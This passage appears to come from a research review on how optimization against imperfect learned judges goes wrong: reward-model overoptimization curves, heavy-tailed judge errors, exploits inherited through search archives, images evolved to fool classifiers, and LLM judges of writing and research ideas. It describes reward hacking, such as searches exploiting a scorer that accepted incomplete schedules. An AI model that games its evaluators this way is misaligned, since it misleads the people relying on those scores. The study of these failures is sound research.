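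Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves turned down more gently. When a language model five times larger wrote the answers, the peak came at almost the same $d$.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to get higher scores from the proxy. The gold curve again rose and then fell, this time as $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model than best-of-N. Best-of-N always selects from the original model's output, so going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 only raises $d$ from 2.4 to 3.2. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A search that makes new candidates from its archive also builds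 on earlier winners. Gao and colleagues didn't study such a search, but by the same reasoning it could move much further from ordinary artifacts than its number of candidates suggests.

The gold model is itself a learned judge, so the experiments show the proxies diverging from another model rather than from human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between labels and what people really want is another source of overoptimization that their setup can't capture.

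*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's comparisons as a proxy for true quality. Discouraging long answers didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that blocking one known exploit leaves others.

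In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. During training on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores on a separate health benchmark rose together until about step 240, when the gold score reached 31.2 percent. The gold score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent, and by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

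How far a judge can take a search before the peak depends on how much its training data told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work this out for normally distributed values. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons, the expected gain over an average answer is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true value, $K$ is the KL divergence that the optimization is allowed to use, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. While $K$ is smaller, more search can still help, but once $K$ exceeds the other term, only more data can raise the ceiling.

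They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from as many as 8,192 answers. The highest gold score each proxy reached closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, though for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. In an open-ended search, $K$ can keep growing as long as the search runs, but $M$ grows only if someone collects more comparisons.

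### Which errors turn the curve down

As a search optimizes an imperfect judge's score, quality can rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which quality could also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on the distribution of the judge's errors, especially its tail, which describes how often extreme errors occur.

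*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors in a judge's scores. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, so extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a lighter tail, then the expected true value returns to the average of all candidates as the score rises. This happens because an extremely high score is most likely the result of a very large error, which is unrelated to the artifact's quality. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound.

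Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove related results in *Whether or Where?* for best-of-N selection when true value has an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches that limit as $N$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tail shrinks exponentially, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it ends up no better than that of a random pick, so if selection helps at all, the searcher should stop at some finite $N$.

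In all these cases the judge's error is independent of true value. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that independent errors can't make the result arbitrarily bad. The result can be worse than random selection only if the judge errs differently on good and bad artifacts.

Gui and colleagues show that a difference in the spread of the judge's errors is enough. Suppose half of all artifacts are sensible and have a value of 1, and the other half are nonsense and have a value of −1. The judge's errors are normally distributed around zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for sensible artifacts and 3 for nonsense, which the judge rarely saw in training. Among artifacts that score 1, 79 percent are sensible. Among those that score 3, about half are. Among those that score 5, fewer than one in a hundred are, because a sensible artifact almost never scores that high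 and nonsense sometimes does. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for open-ended search, in which a judge must often rate artifacts unlike anything in its training data.

A short trial may not reveal the problem. Suppose a flaw affects only the top fraction $\delta$ of a judge's scores. Gui and colleagues show that it can change the average value of the best of $N$ by at most

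$$1 - (1-\delta)^N$$

times the gap between the best and worst possible values. If the flaw affects the top 0.1 percent, this limit is 1 percent of the gap for $N = 10$ and 63 percent for $N = 1{,}000$. They conclude that a test on a finite pool of artifacts can't show that selection remains safe beyond the size of the pool.

For short searches, the evidence on how often real judges fail this way is fairly reassuring. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers scored in the top eighth were at least as good as the average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One of these models did best when choosing between two programs, and its correctness was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. For three others, choosing among more programs made results worse from the start.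 Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models on text from a language model and on random strings of tokens, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed.

Another experiment by Gui and colleagues shows how easily a usable judge can become exploitable. They took 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and changed only the input to a reward model. When the input contained the question and the answer, there was no clear downturn, even with 256 answers to choose from. When it contained only the answer, the results were best with four answers to choose from and 6 percentage points worse with 256. The missing question can't be the whole explanation, because the downturn was not significant when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual format. The change of format may have been partly responsible.

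None of these tests involved an archive, where each round of proposals depends on what the judge passed before.

### Errors that breed

The offspring of an artifact that the judge wrongly passed tend to resemble it, so they often pass because of the same error. Whether they take over depends on how often they pass compared with the offspring of good artifacts.

Let $G_t$ and $B_t$ be the numbers of good artifacts and false passes in the archive after $t$ generations, and suppose that each artifact has one child per generation. The child of a good artifact enters as another good artifact with probability $a$ and as a new false pass with probability $e$. The child of a false pass enters as another false pass with probability $c$. Leaving out the rare cases in which a false pass has a good child, the expected numbers are

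$$G_{t+1} = (1+a)\,G_t, \qquad B_{t+1} = (1+c)\,B_t + e\,G_t$$

so the ratio of false passes to good artifacts, $r_t = B_t/G_t$, changes according to

$$r_{t+1} = \frac{(1+c)\,r_t + e}{1+a}$$

The ratio settles at $e/(a-c)$ if $c$ is smaller than $a$, and grows without limit if $c$ is larger. A fixed-size archive that discards artifacts at random has the same expected balance, because random losses affect both groups equally.

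Suppose, again as an illustration, that $a = 10$ percent, $e = 1$ percent and the archive starts with no false passes. With $c = 5$ percent, false passes end up as about a sixth of the archive. With $c = 50$ percent, they make up half of it after 12 generations and more than 90 percent after 20. In both cases, the judge makes new mistakes on 1 percent of the children of good artifacts.

For some errors, $c$ is probably larger than $a$. Most changes to a working program break it and few improve it, whereas a phrase that the judge overrates can survive almost any change to the text around it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which one mutation of a prompt raised the measured quality of a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by imitating the expected vocabulary, though the system got no more precise at identifying defects. But if a false pass depends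 on an exact arrangement of pixels or words, most of its children will fail and the line will die out.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a takeover. The researchers audited 600 searches, in which a language model repeatedly edited earlier programs, by rerunning the best programs. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput, but the scorer also accepted schedules that contained only three of them. Such a schedule scored 21,277, while the best complete ones scored about 4,400. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had reached its score.

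The scorer was ordinary code, not a learned model, so the case illustrates inheritance rather than the errors of learned judges. An incomplete schedule won in only 3 of 120 runs on that task, and none of the 118 winning schedules audited from searches with a different language model was incomplete. But in 22 of 120 runs on a task about serving requests to a language model, the top program failed a basic check of how many requests it had answered. The recurrence describes what happens once an exploit is in the archive, but how long a search takes to find one varies greatly with the task and the generator.

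### Whether a pass mark ends the pressure

One could object that much of this applies only to ranking. When the judge is used as a filter, an artifact gains nothing by scoring above the pass mark, so the search isn't pushed toward ever larger errors. In OMNI, for example, Zhang and colleagues use only the judge's label of interesting or boring, so a task that passes gains nothing by seeming more interesting.

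The objection is partly right. In the model with normal errors and $s = 3$, if a filter admits the top 10 percent of proposals, the admitted proposals have an average value of about 0.55, whether the search produces a thousand proposals or a million. Unlike the winner's error in best-of-N selection, the filter's errors don't grow merely because the search continues.

This holds only if the proposals stay the same. The filter calculation at the start used only passes and failures, not scores, and the share of admissions that were good still fell from 67 to 4 percent. The recurrence doesn't use scores either. An artifact whose children almost always pass leaves more descendants than one whose children pass occasionally, even if every passing child only just reaches the mark. A pass mark therefore removes the pressure toward extreme scores, but selection still favors lineages whose members pass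 more reliably.

Raising the pass mark may not help. In the invented example with sensible and nonsensical artifacts, raising it from 1 to 3 reduces the sensible share of the archive from two-thirds to one-fifth. Kwa and colleagues' result about high scores also applies to a pass mark, since it concerns all candidates above a threshold. They suggest that it could model an agent that chooses at random among the options it finds acceptable, which is much like a search that picks its parents at random from everything that passed. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, then as the mark rises, the artifacts that pass eventually become no better than the average proposal.

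Many archives also switch from a pass mark to ranking candidates as they fill. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* accepts any candidate into an empty niche, then replaces it only with one the judge scores higher. The score to beat rises with every replacement, even when the new candidate scored higher only because the judge overrated it more.

### Whether variety protects the archive

Rewarding novelty can limit the damage if the measure of novelty detects the trick, because further copies of a trick already in the archive then no longer count as new. The 69 programs in Oved and colleagues' worst run were distinct, yet all exploited the same gap in the scorer. If a judge of stories gives higher scores to those with an introduction that flatters the reader, the search can add that introduction to a war story, a romance and a comedy, and all three will count as new under a measure based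 on plot.

If the novelty measure does detect the trick, the search gains by finding another. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used MAP-Elites to evolve images that an image classifier would confidently place in its categories, with one niche for each category. People could not recognize most of the results. Separate runs found different types of image for the same categories, which the researchers took as a sign that there are many ways to fool the classifier for each category. Rewarding novelty can therefore limit how much of the archive any single trick occupies while the total number of false passes keeps growing.

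Niches also reduce selection pressure, because each elite has beaten only the candidates in its own niche. Suppose 1,000 candidates are spread evenly over 20 niches, 50 in each. The best of 50 lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000. With the poor judge ($s = 3$), the average error in the winning score drops from 9.2 to 6.4, a reduction of only about 30% even though each winner has a twentieth as many competitors. If the search runs 20 times as long, each niche receives 1,000 candidates and the average error returns to 9.2.

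A child can enter a different niche from its parent's, so the niches don't isolate their candidates, and a trick that works in one niche may also work in a similar one. In a single run of Nguyen and colleagues' search, similar images won the niches for three kinds of lizard, and another group of similar images won the niches for three kinds of small, fluffy dog.

More niches also mean more elites that could be false passes. If each of 20 elites independently has a 10 percent chance of being a false pass, the archive has an 88 percent chance of containing at least one. That may be tolerable in a collection of poems, where on average 18 of the 20 are good, but not if the judge was screening for danger.

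## Evolved images that fooled the classifiers judging them

When Nguyen and colleagues ran MAP-Elites in 2014 with an image classifier as its judge, they hoped for an archive of recognizable pictures, with something like a starfish in the starfish niche. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, had already evolved cars and skulls, and the classifier's first guess about such images was often related to the name the breeder had given them. So the generator could make recognizable pictures and the classifier could often label them sensibly, but the search mostly found unrecognizable images.

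### One niche for every class

The researchers used two neural networks as judges. LeNet classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and gets 0.94 percent of them wrong. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, and its top prediction is wrong 42.6 percent of the time. For any image, each network outputs a confidence for every class, which together add up to 100 percent.

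The archive has one niche per class. A new image replaces the current elite in every niche where the classifier's confidence in the new image is higher, so one image can take over several niches at once. This confidence is the search's only measure of quality.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image so that it could mutate. The first stores raw pixels, which start as random noise and mutate independently. The second, also used by Picbreeder, is a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that takes a point's coordinates and returns its colour. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the left and right halves of the image mirror each other, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave makes the image repeat from top to bottom. A single mutation can therefore change a whole pattern.

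### What filled the archive

| Judge | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | pixels | 20,000 | 21.6% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | patterns | 5,000 | 88.1% |

With raw pixels, the search needed fewer than 50 generations to find images that looked like static but that the classifier identified as each digit with at least 99.99 percent confidence. The patterned images had more structure, such as vertical bars for a 1 and a horizontal bar in the lower half for a 2, but they didn't look like handwriting either.

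The researchers suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it was trained on only 60,000 images. AlexNet, trained on far more data, was indeed harder to fool with raw pixels, although the search still reached 99 percent confidence in 45 classes. It was much easier to fool with the patterns. The encoding that had let people breed recognizable pictures also made the classifier easier to exploit, because it could produce the large, regular features that the classifier responded to.

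A confidence threshold high enough to exclude most of the evolved images would also have excluded most real photographs. On 50,000 real photographs, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3 percent, or 86.7 percent for the ones it classified correctly.

Many of the images made sense once a viewer knew the class. The starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball had red stitching on white. An image could score well with only the features that set its class apart from the other 999, and assembling them into a whole object did not raise its score. The search often repeated these features, as in a remote control with many rows of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the classifier's confidence often dropped slightly. They concluded that networks like AlexNet tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall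 structure of an object.

The search did worst on cats and dogs, which take up many of ImageNet's classes. One possible reason is that AlexNet was trained on more images of these animals and so learned to recognize them better. Another is that an image has to score high for one breed and low for all the similar ones, since the confidences must add up to 100 percent. The researchers couldn't tell which was right. The first explanation would be a reason to give a judge more training data, and the second would be a reason to give it a longer list of similar alternatives.

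Nguyen and colleagues also fooled the classifiers without evolution, using gradient ascent, which calculates how each pixel affects the confidence and changes the pixels to raise it. This produced a third kind of mostly unrecognizable image at 99.99 percent confidence. They judged for themselves which images were recognizable, without a panel of viewers, so the study gives no rate of false passes. Some of the evolved images, including a bagel and a strawberry, do resemble their class.

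### Images that worked on other networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether evolved images fooled a classifier only because of some accident of its training, in which case they should not fool a second classifier. They evolved images to fool one network, then tested them on another with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On ImageNet, the two networks assigned the same class to 64 percent of the images, whereas random guesses would agree about once in 1,000. But both networks assigned the same class with at least 99 percent confidence for only 6 percent of the images. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 46 and 27 percent.

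When the two ImageNet networks agreed on an image's class, the network used to evolve the image was more confident 97 percent of the time, so the search had also adapted to the quirks of that network. Networks with different designs agreed less often. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, on 21 percent of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet on 17 percent of the images evolved against AlexNet.

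These tests used images that had evolved against only one network. If several networks judge an image during the search, evolution can alter it until all of them give it a high score. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, by averaging the three confidences. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images that averaged at least 90 percent for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Such an average requires at least 70 percent from every network, so these images fooled all three. The median was 65.2 percent, compared with 88.1 percent for a single network, though the single-network runs had lasted 1,000 generations longer. Since two of the three networks were so similar, the experiment is weak evidence of what a more varied group of judges could do.

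### Retraining on the images that got through

The other repair was to train new classifiers on images that had fooled earlier ones. For MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 evolved images into a new eleventh class, trained a second network on the enlarged dataset and ran the search against it. They added 1,000 of the resulting images to the new class, trained a third network, and repeated the process until they had trained fifteen networks.

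Adding fooling images to the training set didn't help. Median confidence fell to 73 percent for the fourth network and 76 percent for the seventh, but it rose again each time and was 99.15 percent for the fifteenth. By then, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The networks' error rate on real digits stayed close to 1 percent throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

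On ImageNet, one round of retraining seemed to work. The researchers added 9,000 evolved images as a new class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and the classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images dropped from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. Without this surplus, retraining didn't prevent fooling. The error rate on real photographs didn't change.

They then gave the retrained network 70 recognizable images that people had bred on Picbreeder. It had never seen images like these and put 45 of them in the new class. It had learned the style of pattern-producing networks as well as the fault the researchers wanted it to catch.

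This is a serious problem for an archive search, because a generator that uses this encoding can't produce images in any other style. A judge that rejects the style will reject a good picture of a starfish along with a bad one. The drop to 11.7 percent therefore doesn't measure how much better the network had become at telling good pictures from bad. The choice of training images may have made the problem worse, because half of them came from the first generation of each run, before selection had changed them much, and they shared mainly the style with the later images.

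Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the MNIST networks benefited less because simple patterns are harder to tell apart from handwritten digits than from photographs. They tried only one round on ImageNet, using only the pattern encoding, so a longer series of searches or a different generator might still have fooled the network.

### Why the confidence was so high

The researchers' leading explanation is that these classifiers are discriminative models, which learn $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $X$, by drawing boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that contains training examples, so an image far from the boundary may get high confidence even if it is nothing like those examples.

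A generative model learns the joint probability $p(X, y)$, from which one can also calculate how likely the image itself is:

$$p(X) = \sum_y p(X, y), \qquad p(y \mid X) = \frac{p(X, y)}{p(X)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a striped image has a joint probability of $10^{-12}$ with the label "1" and $10^{-16}$ with all the other digits together. Then $p(1 \mid X)$ is 99.99 percent, because "1" is far more probable than the other digits, even though the image is improbable with any label. If a typical handwritten digit has a probability of $10^{-6}$, a judge that also calculated $p(X)$ could discount the striped image as a million times less likely than a real digit. A discriminative model can't make this comparison because it calculates only the probability of each label given the image.

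This would explain why retraining failed on MNIST, since each batch of fooling images would cover only one part of a huge region. But Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test the idea because the generative models of the time didn't scale to images as large as ImageNet's. Clune later told the magazine Nautilus that he didn't think anyone understood very well why networks behave this way.

### The same arrangement as a source of art

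In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune presented nearly the same arrangement as an early version of an Innovation Engine, a system meant to produce interesting things in any domain without human help. It was intended to improve on novelty search by having a network reward new kinds of object instead of new arrangements of pixels. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) describes the long-term aim as an engine that needs no labelled data or domain knowledge.

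Lehman, Risi and Clune write in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* that many of the images from the 2015 work resembled creative depictions of real objects. Nguyen and colleagues entered a selection of their fooling images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, and the images won an award. The exhibition accepted 35.5 percent of submissions and gave awards to 21.3 percent.

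This success is compatible with the fooling results, because the jury wasn't asked to name the object in each picture. A striking pattern can be good art even if it doesn't look like a starfish. People had also chosen which images to submit, so the award is weak evidence of the quality of a whole archive.

Lehman and colleagues came closer to testing recognition. They evolved three-dimensional objects, rendered each from six angles and multiplied the classifier's confidences for the six views, so that an object had to score well from every angle. The search still found shortcuts. Some images contained several bananas or matchsticks when one would have been enough. The classifier's confidence also rose when the researchers let the background colour evolve. They had expected this, because a network whose training images nearly always show fish in water may need a blue background to classify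 something as a fish.

They then asked 23 people 20 questions. Each question named a class and showed three objects to rank by how much they resembled it. The classifier was more than 95 percent confident that the first object belonged to the class and about 20 percent confident in the second. The third was a distractor that it had confidently placed in a different class. The respondents as a group never ranked the distractor first, which suggests that the classifier's confidence is related to what people see. However, respondents were told which class to look for, and an object can be the best of three without being a good likeness. All 20 classes also came from niches where the search had reached high confidence. In the two longest runs, only 15 and 18 percent of niches averaged above 85 percent confidence.

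Viewers who aren't told an image's class may see only a pattern, even if they would accept the image as a starfish once someone mentioned starfish. An archive could therefore have many false passes when viewers are asked "What is this?" and far fewer when they are asked "Could this be a starfish?"

### Vision-language models as breeders

A vision-language model can judge an image against any description, so a search no longer needs a fixed list of classes. Artificial life researchers have started to use this. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) evolve simulations to match a text prompt, then have a second model propose the next prompt after seeing how the simulation has developed. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) show a model pictures of two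 soft virtual robots in motion and select between them on terms such as "adorably" and "weirdly". Human opinion is the only standard for such terms, so finding robots the model wrongly favoured would require human raters.

In the most detailed recent study, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Picbreeder website and replaced its human visitors with a vision-language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model starts from an archived image or a random population, chooses parents from 15 candidates at a time, and publishes one image after 20 generations. Fresh copies of the model rate published images from 1 to 5. When a later session starts from an archived image, the model chooses it from a sample partly reserved for the best-rated images. The instructions call for images that resemble familiar real-world objects.

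After 2,000 sessions, the standard archives contained many recognizable things. Earle and colleagues measured how closely each archive covered 1,824 common nouns. The standard setting scored 0.087, compared with 0.080 for random choices and 0.089 for the original human archive. A few recognizable forms appeared even when selections within each session were random and the model only chose starting images and gave ratings. The model's judgment evidently carries some information about what images depict. It may also matter that the model compares 15 candidates visually, so the search can't climb a numerical score by tiny steps as it did in 2014.

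The more common failure was repetition. Archives filled with dozens of nearly identical foxes or fishbones, and in runs where the model could see its last ten steps, with soda cans viewed from above. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the study's companion website, shows a leaderboard from one such run on which every image is the top of a soda can with a rating of 5.00. The ratings may be fair judgments of how much the images look like a familiar object, but they are poor judgments of interest, because each new near-duplicate still gets full marks and helps attract later sessions to the same subject.

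Unrecognizable images became common when the researchers gave the model 1,000 personas, such as someone searching for the visual equivalent of the smell of cinnamon. Dense, mostly grey patterns made up 10 to 20 percent of the archive in this setting but were almost absent from the others. Earle and colleagues liken them to adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a model go wrong, and *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* compares them to the fooling images of 2014. The researchers suspect that successive personas altered the same images until the images satisfied several preferences at once.

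That remains a guess. The researchers suggest captioning each pattern repeatedly to see whether the descriptions vary, but they leave this and a study with human judges to future work. Some personas also had tastes that favored images close to noise. One preferred images that look like tracking errors on magnetic tape, and another liked bad television reception. A model playing either role could reasonably choose a noisy pattern, even though the instruction was to depict a familiar object.

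The patterns also distorted the measurements. To estimate how many different things an archive depicts, Earle and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption every image, then measured how much the captions varied in meaning. The archives with 1,000 personas scored 0.734, the highest of any setting and about the same as the human archive's 0.730, even though they contained many images the researchers couldn't interpret. The same model had bred the images, so the measure had no held-out judge. If the model interpreted a pattern as a kite during breeding, it could make the same mistake when captioning it.

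Switching models doesn't reliably solve these problems. Smaller Gemini models drifted toward noisy patterns, and two open Qwen models collapsed into them completely, as one would expect if weaker judges are easier to exploit. But the newer Gemini 3 Pro covered fewer of the nouns than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms.

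## Language models as judges of writing, ideas and tasks

One way to check a judge of writing is to have people read the texts it rated highly. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) reports such a check of its search, in which a language model rates texts and sorts them into niches. Bradley, Dai and colleagues took five texts from each of 28 experiments. Six readers, all co-authors or colleagues, rated the texts from 1 to 5 and put each in a category such as romance or horror. Two of them read each text without knowing which method had produced it.

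Human ratings of quality generally rose with the model's scores, but this relationship disappeared among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. Once a niche holds a good text, new texts compete in that range.

Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a search or a model in training exploits its judge. The generator may have found phrasings that raised the judge's confidence without improving the text. But even a judge with no exploitable flaw might rank those texts almost at random, because their scores fall in such a narrow band. The study had little power to distinguish these explanations, with only 140 texts across the whole range of scores and two readers who differed by an average of 0.9 points per text.

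The model's categories differed from the readers' as often as the two readers' differed from each other. When both readers chose the same category, the model's matched it 82 percent of the time, or 95 percent when that category wasn't "neutral". Much of the model's sorting error was therefore on texts that the readers also disagreed about.

### Echoes and bad starts

Bradley and colleagues also tried a cruder judge, an embedding model, on opinion pieces about food. It scored each text by how close its embedding was to that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The search exploited this score, and the top-scoring texts closely resembled the phrase itself.

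Readers preferred the texts chosen by the language model in all four versions of the experiment. These are their average ratings, each based on five texts:

| Start | Mutation | Embedding judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| no human examples | standard | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| human examples | standard | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| no human examples | gradual | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| human examples | gradual | 2.3 | 3.7 |

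The human examples in the table are texts that the researchers placed in the generator's first prompts. Across three writing tasks with standard mutation, readers gave the final texts an average score of 3.9 with human examples and 2.2 without them. But the judge model's total scores for the two kinds of run did not differ significantly.

Bradley and colleagues again suspect reward hacking, in which a search without good examples drifts toward odd texts that the model overrates. But the generator may have written poor texts from the beginning and the judge may have overrated them, which would be an error without exploitation. Ratings of each run's first texts would help decide between these explanations. Each average also covers only 15 texts, and there is an exception in the table, where the vegetable texts did best without human examples under gradual mutation, which changes only one example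 in the prompt at a time.

Human and model ratings also moved in opposite directions when the generator grew from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters. Readers' average rating of the stories rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but the judge's total score for the archive levelled off at a lower value.

### How much disagreement a search adds

A judge and its readers may disagree before any search begins. Let $D$ be the judge's score for an artifact minus the human rating, on the same scale. The disagreement that the search created is then

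$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid \text{kept by the search}] - \mathbb{E}[D \mid \text{not selected}]$$

where the second term is an average over ordinary output from the same generator. If a judge overrates ordinary stories by half a point and archived ones by two points, the search accounts for a point and a half.

The 2023 study does not quite measure this. Readers gave an average rating of 4.1 to texts from a fixed prompt, with no breeding from earlier texts, and 3.5 to texts from a search that bred only from the 100 texts the judge had scored highest. The search may not have caused the lower rating, because shuffling the examples in the fixed prompt also gave 3.5. In every case, readers saw the texts that the judge had scored highest in their niches, so the comparison can only show the effect of breeding. Measuring the effect of the judge's selection would also require ratings of unselected texts,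 which the study does not have.

Studies without search can at least show how large the initial disagreement is. But they cover different artifacts and models, so we can't directly subtract their results from those of the writing study.

### Interest in mathematics problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 crowdworkers with some college mathematics to rate how interesting and difficult contest problems were. They gave 12 language models the same task. The set contained 18 problems, including two controls.

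The researchers compared average ratings using $R^2$, the squared correlation, which is 1 when one set of averages predicts the other perfectly. For interest, the models' $R^2$ with people ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. The $R^2$ between two random groups of the crowdworkers was 0.72. The best models therefore predicted the average human rating about as well as another group of people would. This supports the hope behind OMNI, that a model trained on human writing picks up what people find interesting.

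The averages don't show how much people's ratings differed. Some crowdworkers loved a problem that others found dull, and most models didn't reproduce that spread when asked repeatedly. Mishra and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of ratings must shift to match another. Ratings from two groups of people were 9.5 points apart on the 100-point scale, while the models' ratings were 12.4 to 21.9 points from people's. GPT-5, at 21.2, did worse than the small Mistral 7B, at 12.4. An archive that relies on one such judge would reflect a narrower range of tastes than its audience has.

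The models' ratings of interest also tracked their ratings of difficulty much more closely than people's did. The $R^2$ between a person's ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it was at least 0.9. The reasons models gave for finding a problem interesting correlated only weakly with the reasons people chose.

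A model that confuses difficulty with interest does little harm when it rates 18 problems written by people. But a generator can nearly always make a problem harder, so a search that rewarded the model's ratings would probably produce harder and harder problems, including many that people find tedious. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems in a single pass, rather than through such a search, and people found the valid ones engaging.

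### Novelty of research ideas

Judging a research idea also requires knowing what others have already done. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark in which a model reads an idea along with related work and rates the idea's novelty from 1 to 5. The models tended to rate ideas as somewhat novel even when they were not novel at all. Their ratings differed from the human scores by about one point on average, which the paper describes as a fairly small error. But if the human scores were spread evenly over the scale, a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of only 1.2 points.

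Newer models also lean toward the middle of the scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, avoided extreme scores when rating the benchmark's 1,381 expert-written ideas. In a search for novelty, the judge's most important task is to recognise ideas that deserve a 1, because a filter should reject them.

Model judges can disagree with experts much more when models also write the ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts and models compared how non-obvious research questions were. Experts agreed with each other 60 percent of the time and models agreed with each other 52 percent of the time, but agreement between experts and models fell as low as 22 percent. The experts noticed that many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap without being very original, and the model judges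 may have rewarded that form.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that small changes to the prompt caused large swings in the accuracy of six judge models, especially on generated ideas. Judges asked to choose the more novel of two ideas were also less accurate when at least one of them was generated. An archive in open-ended search soon consists almost entirely of generated artifacts, so a test on human work can overstate a judge's accuracy in the search, even before selection has had any effect.

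Unlike some other studies, *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's novelty scores differed from experts' scores about as much as the experts' scores differed from one another. Across 98 ideas about language processing, the typical difference was 1.70 points between the model and the experts, and 1.73 between one expert and another. The comparison favours the model, because the researchers measured its distance from the experts' combined score, which is less erratic than a single expert's. Still, experts disagree enough that a model's disagreement with one of them doesn't prove the model wrong.

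### Ideas that researchers carried out

Experts can also misjudge an idea they have only read. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea in language processing to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

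Si and colleagues compared these reviews with the scores that experts had given the same ideas on paper, from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

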